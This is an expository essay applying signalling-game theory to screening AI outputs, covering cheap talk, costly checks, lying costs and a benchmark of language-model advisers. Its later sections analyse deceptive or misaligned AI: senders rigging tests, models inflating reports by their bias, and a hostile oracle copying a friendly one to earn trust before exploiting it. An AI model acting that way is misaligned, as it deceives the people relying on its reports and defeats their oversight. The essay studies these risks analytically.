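# Signalling games for screening AI outputs and reported controls

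## Sender-receiver games and the screening of AI outputs

A signalling game is a mathematical model of two parties, one of whom knows something the other wants to know. The informed party, the *sender*, moves first by making a statement, taking a test, offering a warranty, or doing anything else the other party can observe. The uninformed party, the *receiver*, draws what conclusion it can from that move and then acts. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Spence (1973) explained in *Job Market Signaling* how education could inform employers about ability. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a strong deer grows outsized antlers to show that it can survive with them. Economists built the formal theory in the 1980s, and Sobel (2007) surveys it in *Signaling Games*.

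Much work that AI systems produce now reaches people in this form. A programmer has to merge or refuse a patch from a coding agent without reading every line. An employer reads a cover letter that a chatbot may have written. A regulator reads a developer's statement that a dangerous capability has a safeguard around it. The sender in such cases is whoever holds the information: the AI system, a person who uses it, or the company that built it. The receiver may be a person, an institution or an automated checker. *Screening*, in this setting, is the receiver's inspection of what the sender submits and its decision to accept or reject. (Economists also use the word more narrowly. For Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, a screening model is one in which the uninformed party leads, by offering a menu of contracts from which the informed party picks.)

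### The order of moves

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use the framework to ask whether a machine will let a person switch it off. Their person is the sender and their machine the receiver, and they give the person an extra move near the end. Without that addition, the game is the standard one:

1. Chance, which game theorists call Nature, draws the sender's *type* from a set of possible types. Both sides know the probabilities.
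2. The sender sees its type and chooses a message.
3. The receiver sees the message, but not the type, and chooses an action.
4. Both sides collect payoffs, which may depend on the type, the message and the action.

The type is what the sender knows and the receiver does not, such as whether a piece of code works or whether a system shares its user's aims. The sender may choose a *control* instead of a message, or along with one. A control is something that shapes or backs the submission, such as a prompt setting, a check, a disclosure or a safety measure. A *reported control* is a statement, possibly false, that a control is in place.

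The receiver's action can be a price, a wage or a course of treatment. In the simplest version, the receiver just says yes or no, as when a buyer accepts or rejects the warranty and price that a used-car seller proposes. A small example of this kind can illustrate most of the theory.

Suppose that half of all AI outputs are good and half are bad, and that the sender knows which is which. Acceptance is worth 1 to the sender whatever the quality, and rejection is worth 0. The receiver gains 1 from accepting a good output, loses 2 from accepting a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting either. If it believes that an output is good with probability p, acceptance gives it on average

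p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2,

which is positive only when p is above 2/3. With nothing to go on, p is 1/2, acceptance loses 0.5 on average, and the receiver rejects everything, including the half that is good. If it could see quality directly, it would accept the good half and earn 0.5 per output. A signal is useful here to the extent that it recovers some of that 0.5.

### Equilibrium, and beliefs about surprises

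A solution to the game has to specify what each side does and also what the receiver believes after each message. The usual solution concept is the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (PBE). The version that Benavoli and colleagues state comes down to conditions on beliefs, on the receiver and on the sender:

- **Beliefs.** After every possible message the receiver has a probability for each type. If some type does send the message in equilibrium, those probabilities follow from Bayes' rule: each type counts in proportion to how common it is and how often it sends that message.
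- **Receiver.** After every possible message the receiver takes the action that is best for it, given its belief.
- **Sender.** Each type sends the message that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond.

In the example, half of the outputs are good. If every good output and half of the bad ones carry a certain mark, then marked outputs make up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the total, and marked good outputs make up 0.5 of the total. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief that a marked output is good is 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3.

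The formula fails for a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, because the message has a total probability of zero and the formula would divide by it. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, write out the definition for a game with two types, two messages and two actions, and they let the receiver hold any belief after such a message. This has large effects, because senders often avoid a message because of what the receiver would conclude from it. Kreps and Sobel explain that the definition does not let a receiver deter a message by threatening to "blow up the world", since carrying out the threat would not be its best action under any belief. They add that the receiver can still "threaten with beliefs", which means assuming the worst about anyone who sends the unexpected message and responding accordingly.

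Suppose a programmer is convinced that any patch with a formal proof attached must be hiding something. If no one attaches proofs, the programmer never sees a case that could change this belief. Spence noticed that employers' beliefs about levels of education that no applicant chooses survive for the same reason. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) by itself does not rule out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs or play, but theorists have proposed extra conditions, called *refinements*, that do.

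Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a *separating* equilibrium, different types send different messages, so the message reveals the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it. In a *semi-separating* equilibrium, at least one type randomises between messages, so the message is partly informative. One game can have several of these equilibria.

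### A claim that costs nothing

A sender can attach the sentence "this was checked" to an output. Adding it takes no effort and commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot verify it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

If the receiver accepted outputs with the claim more often than outputs without it, senders with good and bad outputs would both make the claim, since acceptance is worth 1 to each and making the claim doesn't reduce their payoff. The receiver's belief that an output with the claim is good would then be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so it would do better to reject. Accepting outputs with and without the claim at the same positive rate also fails, because the average belief across all outputs has to be 1/2, so at least one of the messages must leave the receiver below its threshold. This leaves an equilibrium in which both types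 make the claim, the receiver ignores it and rejects every output, and both sides get 0.

In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sobel points out that every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium has a babbling one, even if the two sides want the same thing. The sender has no reason to send informative messages if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention to uninformative messages. Sobel also explains that cheap talk can affect the receiver's action only if different types of sender want different actions. The claim in the example fails because the sender always wants acceptance, just as a job applicant always wants the higher wage.

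Suppose instead that the sender's payoff from having a bad output accepted is −0.5, perhaps because it later has to deal with the failure. A sender with a bad output then prefers rejection (0) to acceptance (−0.5), while a sender with a good output still prefers acceptance. "This was checked" can now separate the types perfectly, because a sender with a bad output has nothing to gain by saying it. This works even though sending the message doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that when the sender's and receiver's interests only partly align, cheap talk can convey coarse but not precise information.

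### A check that costs more when the output is bad

Spence asked how employers could learn anything from education if every applicant wants the job. He took the least favourable case, in which education adds nothing to a worker's productivity. Workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y, counting money, time and effort, and costs a Group II worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

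Each applicant chooses either 0 or y*, because nobody gains by choosing any other amount of education. Group I stays at zero if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. Group II acquires the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, the employer's belief is correct because the workers with the education are the more productive ones, even though the education did not make them so.

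All of this depends on what Spence called his critical assumption, that signalling costs fall as productivity rises. If costs were equal, everyone would make the same choice. The general form of the assumption is the *single-crossing condition*. As Sobel states it, if a lower type is willing to send a higher signal in return for a better response from the receiver, then any higher type strictly prefers to do so. The name comes from a diagram with the signal on the horizontal axis and the receiver's response on the vertical axis, where each type's curves join combinations that it finds equally good. A lower type's curve is steeper because that type needs more compensation for each extra unit of signal, so it can cross a higher type's curve only once. Higher types therefore never send lower signals than lower types do.

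We can apply this to AI outputs by replacing the sentence "this was checked" with a check that the receiver can see. Suppose the check lowers the sender's payoff by 0.4 when the output is good and by 1.2 when it is bad. The check could be a demanding test suite. Good code passes it as it stands, but a sender with bad code must spend effort rigging the tests. Suppose also that the receiver accepts checked outputs and rejects all others.

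- A sender with a good output gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by checking and 0 by not checking. It checks.
- A sender with a bad output would get 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 by checking and gets 0 by not checking. It does not check.
- The belief that an output is good is therefore 1 after a check and 0 without one. Acceptance gives the receiver 1 in the first case and would give it −2 in the second, so its rule is the best it can do.

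The receiver now earns the full 0.5 per output, but the sender with a good output gets only 0.6, compared with 1 if the receiver could see the quality. Sobel shows that this loss is typical of standard signalling games, where every type except the lowest does worse in a separating equilibrium than it would if the receiver knew its type.

Whether a signal leaves people better off depends on what would happen without it. In Spence's model with two groups of equal size, an employer without a signal pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 2 − y*/2, which is less than 1.5 for every y* above 1, so both groups lose. In the example with AI outputs, the receiver would reject everything without the check, so the check makes nobody worse off. But if 90% of outputs were good, the receiver would accept unchecked work, since 0.9 is above the 2/3 threshold, and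 every sender would get 1. The separating equilibrium, in which a good output earns its sender only 0.6, would still exist, because the share of good outputs doesn't affect the signalling costs or the prize that determine it.

There is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks. The receiver rejects every output, checked or not, because it believes that a checked output is probably bad. No sender then has a reason to check, so the belief is never tested. The belief is odd, because a sender with a bad output would lose by checking even if acceptance were certain, but PBE allows it. Spence found uninformative equilibria in his market too, and wrote that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". In one example, everyone acquires a modest amount of education because employers would treat anyone without it as a member of Group I. The requirement looks like a working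 standard, but it doesn't distinguish between the groups because everyone meets it.

### When the check becomes cheap

Suppose the cost of the check falls to 0.1 for a good output and 0.3 for a bad one, as it might if software took over most of the labour. The separating equilibrium no longer exists, even though a bad output still costs three times as much to check as a good one and single crossing still holds. If the receiver accepted every checked output, a sender with a bad output would get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by checking. Both types would therefore check, the belief would return to 1/2, and the receiver would want to reject. If the receiver rejected every checked output, neither type would check.

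Apart from the equilibrium in which nobody checks, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomize. Senders with good outputs always check, senders with bad outputs check with probability b, and the receiver accepts a checked output with probability a.

The receiver is willing to randomise only if acceptance and rejection are equally good for it, which happens when its belief is exactly 2/3. By Bayes' rule the belief after a check is

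0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5b) = 1 / (1 + b),

and this equals 2/3 when b = 1/2. So the bad type checks half the time. It is willing to randomise, in turn, only if checking gives it exactly what not checking gives, which is 0. Checking gives a × 1 − 0.3, so a = 0.3: the receiver accepts three checked outputs in ten. The good type then gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by checking, which is better than 0, so it does check. Any output without a check is certainly bad, and the receiver rejects it.

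Each side's probability comes from the other side's payoffs. The acceptance rate of 0.3 equals the bad type's cost of checking, and the bad type's rate of one half follows from the receiver's threshold of 2/3.

Lowering the cost of the check makes both the receiver and the sender with a good output worse off. Now 75% of outputs carry a check, and the receiver accepts 22.5% of all outputs, of which 15 percentage points are good and 7.5 are bad. Its average payoff is 0.15 × 1 − 0.075 × 2 = 0, the same as if it rejected everything. The payoff of a sender with a good output falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though its cost has dropped by three quarters. In this example, a check separates the types only when it costs the good type less than the prize of 1 and the bad type more than 1. The bad type's cost is now 0.3, which is too low to deter it.

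If the sender can repeat the check in some fresh form and bears the cost each time, the receiver can restore separation by demanding n checks. Bad types stay out when 0.3n is above 1, which takes at least four checks, and good types take part when 0.1n is below 1, which allows up to nine. Any demand from four to nine therefore separates the types, and four has the lowest cost, bringing the costs back to 0.4 and 1.2. This range corresponds to Spence's range of education requirements between 1 and 2. Spence warned that a difference in costs is necessary for a signal to work but not sufficient, because signals of a suitable size must also exist, and this applies to checks as well. If education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would not keep Group I out, and three would cost Group II more than the higher wage is worth.

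### Costs of lying, and evidence that nobody can fake

The check in the example imposes a cost on the sender even when the output is good, but a claim can also carry a cost only when it is dishonest. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants to seem better than it is. If the sender's true type is t and it claims to be t′, it bears a cost kC(t′, t), where C rises ever more steeply as the claim moves away from the truth and k scales the overall cost. Kartik suggests that such a cost could come from random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, or people's dislike of lying.

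With only two types, a penalty for false claims has an effect similar to that of the costly check, except that the good type bears no cost. If the claim "this was checked" is free but carries an expected penalty of 0.3 when false, the same calculation as before shows that the bad type makes the claim half the time and the receiver accepts it with probability 0.3, but the good type now keeps the full 0.3. If the expected penalty is above 1, there is an equilibrium with no false claims. In that equilibrium no one incurs the penalty, the good type gets its full 1 and the receiver gets its full 0.5. With these numbers, a credible penalty for lying works better than an expensive check, but the example leaves out the cost of the audits that the penalty requires.

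Kartik's own model has a continuous range of types from 0 to 1, and nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so it is not fooled on average. A sender who told the truth would be discounted too and would look worse than it is. Because no sender can claim a type above 1, the highest types have little room to exaggerate and pool on the highest messages. Some pooling remains however large k is. As k grows, reports approach the truth, and as k shrinks towards zero, claims become highly inflated and more types pool.

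At k = 0 the model is cheap talk. At the opposite extreme lying is impossible, and the sender can only choose between showing its evidence and withholding it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) both analysed this case. Milgrom found in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Economists call the argument *unravelling*. Suppose that outputs have test scores from 0 to 10, all equally common, and that the sender can attach a log that nobody can forge. If the receiver judged an output without a log by the overall average of 5, every sender with a score of 6 or more would attach the log. The outputs left without one would then average 2.5, so senders with scores of 3, 4 and 5 would attach theirs too. The average of the rest would fall to 1, then to 0.5, until only outputs with a score of 0 came without a log.

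In the two-type example, good outputs come with a log of this kind and the receiver rejects the rest, so nobody wastes anything on signalling. This works only under strict conditions. Sobel stresses that full revelation depends on the two sides agreeing about which evidence is better. The receiver must also be sure that the sender has a log to show, since otherwise the sender may be silent only because it has none. Some facts can also be proved in only one direction. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing but cannot prove that she has no more, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, passing a test shows that a language model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it.

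### When the sender is a trained system

The sender in these models weighs acceptance against cost. This is a familiar simplification for a job applicant or a company selling a product, but it needs more defence for a language model. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that classical game theory implicitly gives every player beliefs and desires, and that one cannot simply extend this assumption to AI systems. Benavoli and colleagues explicitly assume that their machine is an agent that seeks to maximise a utility function. In the accept-or-reject example, the payoff of 1 for acceptance must represent something specific, such as a training reward for accepted outputs, or developers' tendency to keep and deploy systems whose work users accept.

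On that reading, the signalling model does not require the sender to have intentions. Spence remarked that an applicant who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling". The applicant responds to the wages on offer, employers revise their beliefs as they see how their hires perform, and the market is in equilibrium when those beliefs stop changing. Training could shape an AI's outputs in a similar way. If human raters accept outputs containing the words "this was checked" slightly more often than others, and training rewards acceptance, the words will spread to good and bad outputs alike until they no longer help raters distinguish between them.

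Whether training leads there is an empirical question, and the assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Training may end before behaviour settles, or may reward something different from what deployment rewards. A lying cost applies to a model only if false reports affect its training or later use. The system may also have no usable information about whether its output is good, in which case it has no private type to reveal, whatever the costs or penalties.

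## Language-model advisers whose interests differ from the user's

The claim "this was checked" was uninformative in the earlier example because every sender wanted acceptance. An adviser's interests are often closer to the user's. Suppose a shop runs a language-model assistant that can tell how much a product is worth to a customer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer decides how much to spend. The shop earns a commission, so it wants the customer to spend a little more than the product is worth, but not so much that the customer returns it. Both want the customer to spend more on a better product and disagree only about how much.

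Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a sender in this position can convey with messages that cost nothing. In the version of their model that later work uses most, chance draws a state s between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees s and sends a message, the receiver chooses an action a, and the payoffs are

receiver: −(a − s)²

sender: −(a − s − b)²

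The receiver does best when a equals s, and the sender does best when a equals s + b. Both sides know b, the sender's *bias*, which is positive here.

### Why only intervals survive

Suppose the sender always reported the state s and the receiver believed it. With a bias b of 0.1, a sender at s = 0.5 could report 0.6 and get exactly the action it wants, so the receiver would be wrong to believe reports. The receiver can't fix this by subtracting 0.1 from every report, because the sender would then add 0.2. No separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own message, exists for any positive b, because a sender at s could send the message for s + b instead.

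Coarser messages can be sustained in equilibrium. Given any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to s + b, so it prefers the lower action at every state up to some cut-off and the higher action at every state above it. The states that lead to a given action therefore form an interval, and the receiver learns from a message only which interval contains s.

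Wolitzky (2024) proves this for a wide class of preferences in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, and shows that the number of intervals has an upper limit. With the payoffs above, the sender's favourite action at the cut-off, s + b, is exactly halfway between the two actions on offer. The receiver takes the lower action only for states below the cut-off, so that action can't be above the cut-off. It is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1, which limits the number of intervals.

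The same halfway condition fixes the cut-offs. The receiver's best action for an interval is its midpoint. If the intervals below and above a cut-off t have lengths L and L′, the two actions are t − L/2 and t + L′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (L′ − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length L₁, then N intervals have a total length of N × L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

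2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so two is the maximum. The intervals run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each, so it is indifferent between them. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and prefers the lower action, and a sender at 0.4 wants 0.5 and prefers the higher one, so neither gains by switching messages. When b is 0.25 or more, two intervals are impossible and only babbling remains.

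The theory doesn't specify the words the sender uses. A sender in the upper interval could truthfully say "it is worth more than 0.3". Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that every equilibrium of this game has a truthful version, in which the sender names its interval or recommends the matching action. So the model predicts that a biased adviser will be vague, but the adviser need not say anything false.

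### Both sides lose from the vagueness

At b = 0.1, the receiver's average loss is about 0.031 with two intervals, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing and 0 if it learns s exactly. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², here 0.01, because the receiver's errors average out to zero. So the sender would also do better on average if it could commit to revealing s exactly. It can't, because after seeing s it gains by inflating the report.

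An equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof of this theorem and repaired the proof. Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, which both sides prefer in advance. Standard refinements do not help select an equilibrium, because they work by restricting beliefs after surprising messages. Blume and colleagues explain that any cheap-talk outcome can arise in an equilibrium that uses every message, so that no message is a surprise.

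Wolitzky describes a condition from Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) that selects among the equilibria by requiring that the sender with the lowest state would not want to prove its state if it could. Under babbling with b = 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.5. A sender at s = 0 wants 0.1, so it would rather prove its state and get 0. With two intervals it gets 0.15, which it prefers to 0 because 0.15 is closer to the 0.1 it wants, so only the two-interval equilibrium meets the condition.

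### A test with language models as senders

Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned this model into a benchmark whose design they fixed before collecting any messages. They used four language models as senders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt gave the language model the state, the bias and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, another instructed the language model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed that "accurate and honest communication is important". Each combination of language model, bias and prompt version was tested on 200 states, for a total of 12,000 messages.

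The researchers used a statistical receiver, rather than a person, to interpret the messages. They fitted a separate receiver for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and it learned to estimate the state from the model's messages. To measure how informative the messages were, they sorted the states and the receiver's actions into 20 equal bins each and calculated the normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action's bin reduces uncertainty about the state's bin. A score of 1 means that the action's bin determines the state's bin, and 0 means that it gives no information about it.

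| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness measured | Typical report at state s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 1.00 | 0.99 | s |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 + 0.999s |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 + 0.994s |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 + 0.968s |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 + 0.904s |

Informativeness fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but it stayed at 1.8 to 4.2 times the equilibrium level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most informative, averaging 0.97, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least, averaging 0.78.

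These figures depend on how the receiver reads the messages. About 98% of the messages contained a number, often nothing else. A receiver that relied only on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, could not recover the value of a string such as "0.0592". It failed a check that Hasani Balyani and colleagues had specified at zero bias, where the receiver should recover the state almost perfectly. Its estimate of average informativeness, 0.30, therefore does not confirm the theory, even though it is close to the equilibrium average of 0.32. A receiver that took the stated number at face value scored 0.70, and the main receiver, which learned how each model's numbers relate to the state, scored 0.86.

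The planned primary measure has a different problem. The researchers intended to count the steps in the receiver's actions as the state rises, and to report over-revelation if there were more steps than equilibrium intervals. The count was about two for every bias, including zero, so by this measure there was no over-revelation. But the counting rule penalises each extra step so heavily that, with 200 states, even a perfectly truthful sender would score two. The paper concedes that the count misses the behaviour. Its main finding therefore rests on informativeness, which was planned as a robustness check. The gap is large enough that this hardly threatens the result, but pre-specification protects it less than the term suggests.

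### Precise and inflated

The last column of the table is the most relevant to honesty. The models typically reported the state plus an amount very close to their own bias. At a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the fitted line gives a report of about 0.49. An equilibrium sender would convey only that the state is above 0.26, and the receiver would choose 0.63. The models revealed far more information than an equilibrium sender would but overstated the state, so their dishonesty differed from the kind the theory allows for.

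A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state, but one who doesn't will err in a predictable direction. If reports followed that line, a customer who bought whenever the reported value was above 0.5 would buy whenever the true value was above about 0.41. Even so, a credulous customer facing a constant exaggeration of 0.12 has an average squared error of 0.0144, less than half the 0.0352 for a fully rational receiver in equilibrium.

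Whether the inflated number is a lie depends partly on how one reads it. A bare "0.49" could be a claim about the state or a recommended action. As a recommendation, it would be an honest statement of what the sender wants, but most users of a shopping assistant would probably read it as an assessment of the product. The paper concludes that "the strategic incentive to mislead is, for now, not being exploited", which is hard to reconcile with an offset that follows the bias to within 0.01.

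The models did not give up payoff by being candid, at least against this receiver, although the paper implies that they did by also calling the equilibrium the strategic optimum. The receiver was fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to undo the exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, the receiver's measured loss was 0.0103, which puts the sender's loss at about 0.025, half the equilibrium figure of 0.050. The equilibrium is the outcome when a sender will exploit a receiver's trust in each new case. A fitted receiver does not test whether the sender would do this, because it would correct for any additional exaggeration that the sender applied consistently.

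### People reveal too much as well

Human senders also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, ran laboratory experiments on Crawford and Sobel's model. Senders conveyed less as interests diverged, and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But messages contained more information about the state than they would in that equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects in both a three-state and a five-state game.

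One possible explanation for these results is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In *level-k* models, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes what it hears. A more sophisticated sender exploits that receiver by reporting s + b, the best message to someone who takes numbers literally. A more sophisticated receiver discounts for the exaggeration, and so on. The language models' behaviour matches the sender's first step of strategic thinking, so it need not reflect any special commitment to honesty.

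The comparison with people is weaker for receivers, because Cai and Wang's had to judge for themselves how far to trust a message, whereas the benchmark's statistical receiver had samples of the sender's messages alongside the true states. Overcommunication by senders does more harm when receivers are credulous. According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), people often trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives, and researchers still disagree over whether language models reproduce, amplify or weaken such biases.

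### A payoff in the prompt and a payoff in training

Laboratory researchers try to control their subjects' incentives by paying them. The benchmark instead stated the payoff as a formula in a prompt, and nothing happened to a model whose message earned a low score. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) has the same limitation. It gave 18 models the payoffs of simple two-player games and checked whether the models did what they said they would.

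The formula had some effect, since the exaggeration grew with b. Instructions about what to care about had almost no effect. Informativeness under the payoff-maximising prompt differed from that under the honesty prompt by +0.037 or −0.022, depending on the receiver. A model pursuing the stated payoff should have reacted more, unless it already took s + b to be the best message. The prompts don't explain how the receiver will interpret messages, so the results could reflect either strategic exaggeration aimed at a receiver who takes messages literally, or a trained habit of giving precise numbers combined with some arithmetic on the figures supplied. The second explanation is quite plausible for Llama, which correctly named the receiver's and the sender's ideal actions in 1 case out of 15, compared with 15 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

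Suppose instead that training rewarded a model whenever users' actions came close to s + b. If users always took its numbers at face value, reporting s + b would earn the highest reward, and training might well produce the same behaviour as the prompt. If users began to discount the numbers, larger exaggerations would earn more, users would discount further, and the numbers could lose much of their meaning. The benchmark's result is therefore most likely to carry over to trained incentives when users are naive, and it provides little evidence about users who adapt.

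Repeated play among people gives some reason to expect the second pattern. In an experiment reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences advised one receiver, and they exaggerated more over time. The senders in that game compete, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's, so the parallel is loose. Simulated learning algorithms are closer to language-model training, and Condorelli and Furlan (2024) found that they tend to convey less information as the bias grows. A direct test would be to train a language model on the benchmark's payoff against a receiver that keeps updating, then give it the same 200 states.

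The receiver may also know less about a bias that comes from training. In the benchmark, the experimenters specified the bias as a number. A bias that a model learns from sales data or user ratings may not appear in any prompt, and its developer may not have measured it. Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows b exactly and can allow for it, but the shop's customer would have to guess the size of the assistant's bias and might not be sure it has one.

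## Advice from an AI whose alignment is unknown

The customer in the shop example had to guess the size of the assistant's bias, but she could assume they both wanted her to spend more on a better product. Some advisers may want the opposite of what the receiver wants. In the models below, the sender's type is its goal, which either matches the receiver's (an *aligned* adviser) or opposes it (a *misaligned* one).

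*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study this problem. An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. In the proposal, a chess player gets advice from an oracle that plays far better than the player or the opponent. A random draw determines whether the oracle's goal is for the player to win or to lose. The player knows the probabilities but not the result.

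Miller and colleagues suggested training the player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle by self-play, the method behind DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. The player would pick a move before hearing the advice and could then keep or change that move, which would show whether the advice had any effect. They most wanted to find the probability of friendliness below which the player does best to ignore the oracle. They thought a threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for dealing with more powerful oracles than a threshold of 20%. The paper reports no experiment, so its value lies in its analysis of what the two oracles would do.

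Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors and only an AI oracle knows which. A player who guesses finds it with probability 1/N. A player who follows the oracle's advice finds it whenever the oracle is friendly, so following is better if the chance that the oracle is friendly is above 1/N. With ten doors, following an oracle that is 80% likely to be hostile is still better than guessing, since it succeeds 20% of the time and guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Similarly, a chess player in a nearly hopeless position has little to lose by following such advice.

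If the chance of friendliness is below 1/N, the hostile oracle can't always name an empty door, because the player would do better by avoiding whatever door it named. With ten doors and a 5% chance of friendliness, the hostile oracle has to name the prize door about 5% of the time to make its advice worthless.

### Why a hostile oracle copies a friendly one

In another game from Miller and colleagues, the player opens two doors in turn, and an oracle that may be friendly or hostile suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest are empty. Suppose there are 100 doors and the prizes are worth 10 and 1. If the oracle is likely enough to be friendly, the game has a separating equilibrium. The friendly oracle names the door with the great prize first, and the player trusts the second suggestion only if the first door had the great prize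 behind it. A hostile oracle would have to give the player 10 to earn this trust, and could then use it to withhold at most 1. It does better by naming an empty door first, which reveals that it is hostile.

The game can also include a trap that subtracts 100 from the player's payoff, but only if the player opens its door second. If finding the great prize earned the player's trust, a hostile oracle would name the great prize first and the trap second, leaving the player with 10 − 100 = −90. If it named an empty door first and the player then guessed, the player would end up with only −0.9 on average. The hostile oracle therefore prefers to copy the friendly one, so no separating equilibrium exists. After finding the great prize, a player who picks the second door at random loses 1 on average, so the player should follow the second suggestion only if the oracle is at least 98% likely to be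 friendly.

A helpful act distinguishes an aligned adviser from a hostile one only if the hostile adviser would lose more by performing it than it would gain from the resulting trust. The same comparison determined whether a costly check could separate good outputs from bad ones. If the later stakes are much larger than the early ones, most helpful acts don't distinguish the two advisers, including deference to a human when the hostile adviser loses little by deferring.

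In chess, even a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand, because its best move may look strange to a person. A hostile oracle looks for moves whose flaws appear only several turns later. Miller and colleagues note that a player who can judge advice only roughly should expect it to be much better or much worse than it looks.

### Choosing what the adviser can use

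If an adviser's messages can't reveal its goal, the receiver can still limit the information the adviser has. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this option for a designer, such as a hospital, that must decide which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Treating is therefore at least as good on average as not treating if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 1/2.

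From past data, the designer knows the share p of patients who need treatment in each group, such as an age bracket. It doesn't know how other attributes, such as the timing of a patient's irregular heartbeats, relate to that need. The AI does know. The game then goes as follows:

1. The designer chooses which attributes the AI may use, knowing how common each attribute is.
2. The AI reports what share of patients with each attribute needs treatment.
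3. The designer treats patients for whom the reported share is at least 1/2.

An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to minimize the designer's payoff and may lie, but its figures must average to p, or the designer would know they were false. Its recommendations must also be worth following according to its own figures, so it must report a share of at least 1/2 for everyone it recommends treating.

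Suppose p is 0.3 and the AI may use one attribute, which marks 10% of patients. At best, all the marked patients need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.1. At worst, none of them need it, a misaligned AI claims they all do, and the designer loses 0.1. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because that would require at least 45% of all patients to need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% do. An attribute that marks 30% of patients raises the possible gain and loss to 0.3 each.

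If p is 0.4, a misaligned AI has more room to lie. Suppose an attribute marks exactly the 40% of patients who need treatment. The AI can report that none of them need it and that two thirds of the other 60% do. This is consistent with the known average, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The designer then treats the 60% who don't need treatment and loses 0.6. To rule this out, the attribute must mark less than 20% of patients. More than 80% are then unmarked, so claiming that half of them need treatment would imply an average above 0.4.

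Fudenberg and Liang suppose that the designer puts a weight of α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best case. With p at 0.4, the best choices are:

| Attribute revealed | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Marks just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

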